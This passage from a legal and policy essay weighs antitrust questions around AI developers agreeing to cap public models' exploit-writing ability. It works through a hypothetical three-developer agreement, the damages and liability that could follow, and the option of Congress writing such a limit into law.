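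No design removes the conflict over open weights. A fair test would measure what users can do with a model, without requiring any particular safeguard. A weak open model would pass, but a strong one would fail where an equally strong closed model passed, because users can remove the open model's safeguards. That result would favour Anthropic over Z.ai, but it would reflect a real difference in danger. Regulators would have to decide whether the danger justified the loss of competition, and they should be reluctant to leave that decision to Anthropic.

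The objection is much stronger against a cap on general ability, such as the one Pachocki proposes, than against a limit on exploit writing, because a general cap would stop competition over the industry's main product. A limit on exploit writing leaves a challenger free to build a better model for everything else, so it protects the leaders less and is probably easier to defend in court.

### Three developers and a cyber limit

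Suppose developers A, B and C supply most of the paid market for frontier models. They agree not to give the public any model that can complete more than 8 of the 16 steps in a standard exploit-writing test. Each may sell stronger versions to vetted defenders. They tell each other their scores before every launch, and a company that breaks the agreement pays the other two.

A penetration-testing firm that wanted a stronger model sues. It can easily prove an agreement because the developers signed one. It argues that the agreement plainly restricts output and is illegal per se. The developers reply that they still compete on everything else and that the limit makes their products safer. If the judge applies the rule of reason, the firm can argue that the developers could have admitted more testers to the vetted tier. If the firm wins on behalf of all similar customers, and they together lost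 $100 million, the court triples the damages to $300 million and can make any one of the three developers pay all of it.

The developers' lawyers would probably suggest a looser arrangement, in which an independent body publishes the test and recommends a maximum of 8 steps, and each company decides separately whether to follow it. This would sharply reduce the legal risk, but it would also give A much less reason to trust that C will stay within the limit.

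Under the Schiff–Banks bill, they could keep the firm agreement. They would notify the Justice Department of the limit and their aim of reducing the risk of cyberattacks. But if B's executives had written in emails that the agreement would conveniently delay C's next launch, B might fail to prove that safety was essentially the agreement's only purpose, and lose the exemption. The attorney general could also try to stop the agreement by arguing that it drove customers to an open-weight model with no safeguards.

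Suppose C releases a model that completes 11 steps and earns an extra $300 million. A and B can't expect a court to make C pay them if the agreement was an illegal restraint. Even if it was legal, a court would enforce the agreed payment only if the amount was a reasonable estimate of their losses. The FTC could act if C had told customers that it was keeping to the limit. If C had put the limit into its Californian framework, it could owe $1 million for the violation, or nothing if it changed the framework before the launch and published its reasons. C might later owe the most to a hospital that could prove an attacker had used C's model. The hospital's lawyers would present the limit of 8 as evidence that C knew about a reasonable precaution and ignored it.

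If Congress wrote the same limit into law, the companies wouldn't need an exemption because, as Felstead points out, obeying a legal requirement isn't a conspiracy. Congress could set the fine above $300 million, and the limit would also apply to a developer D that had never joined the agreement.
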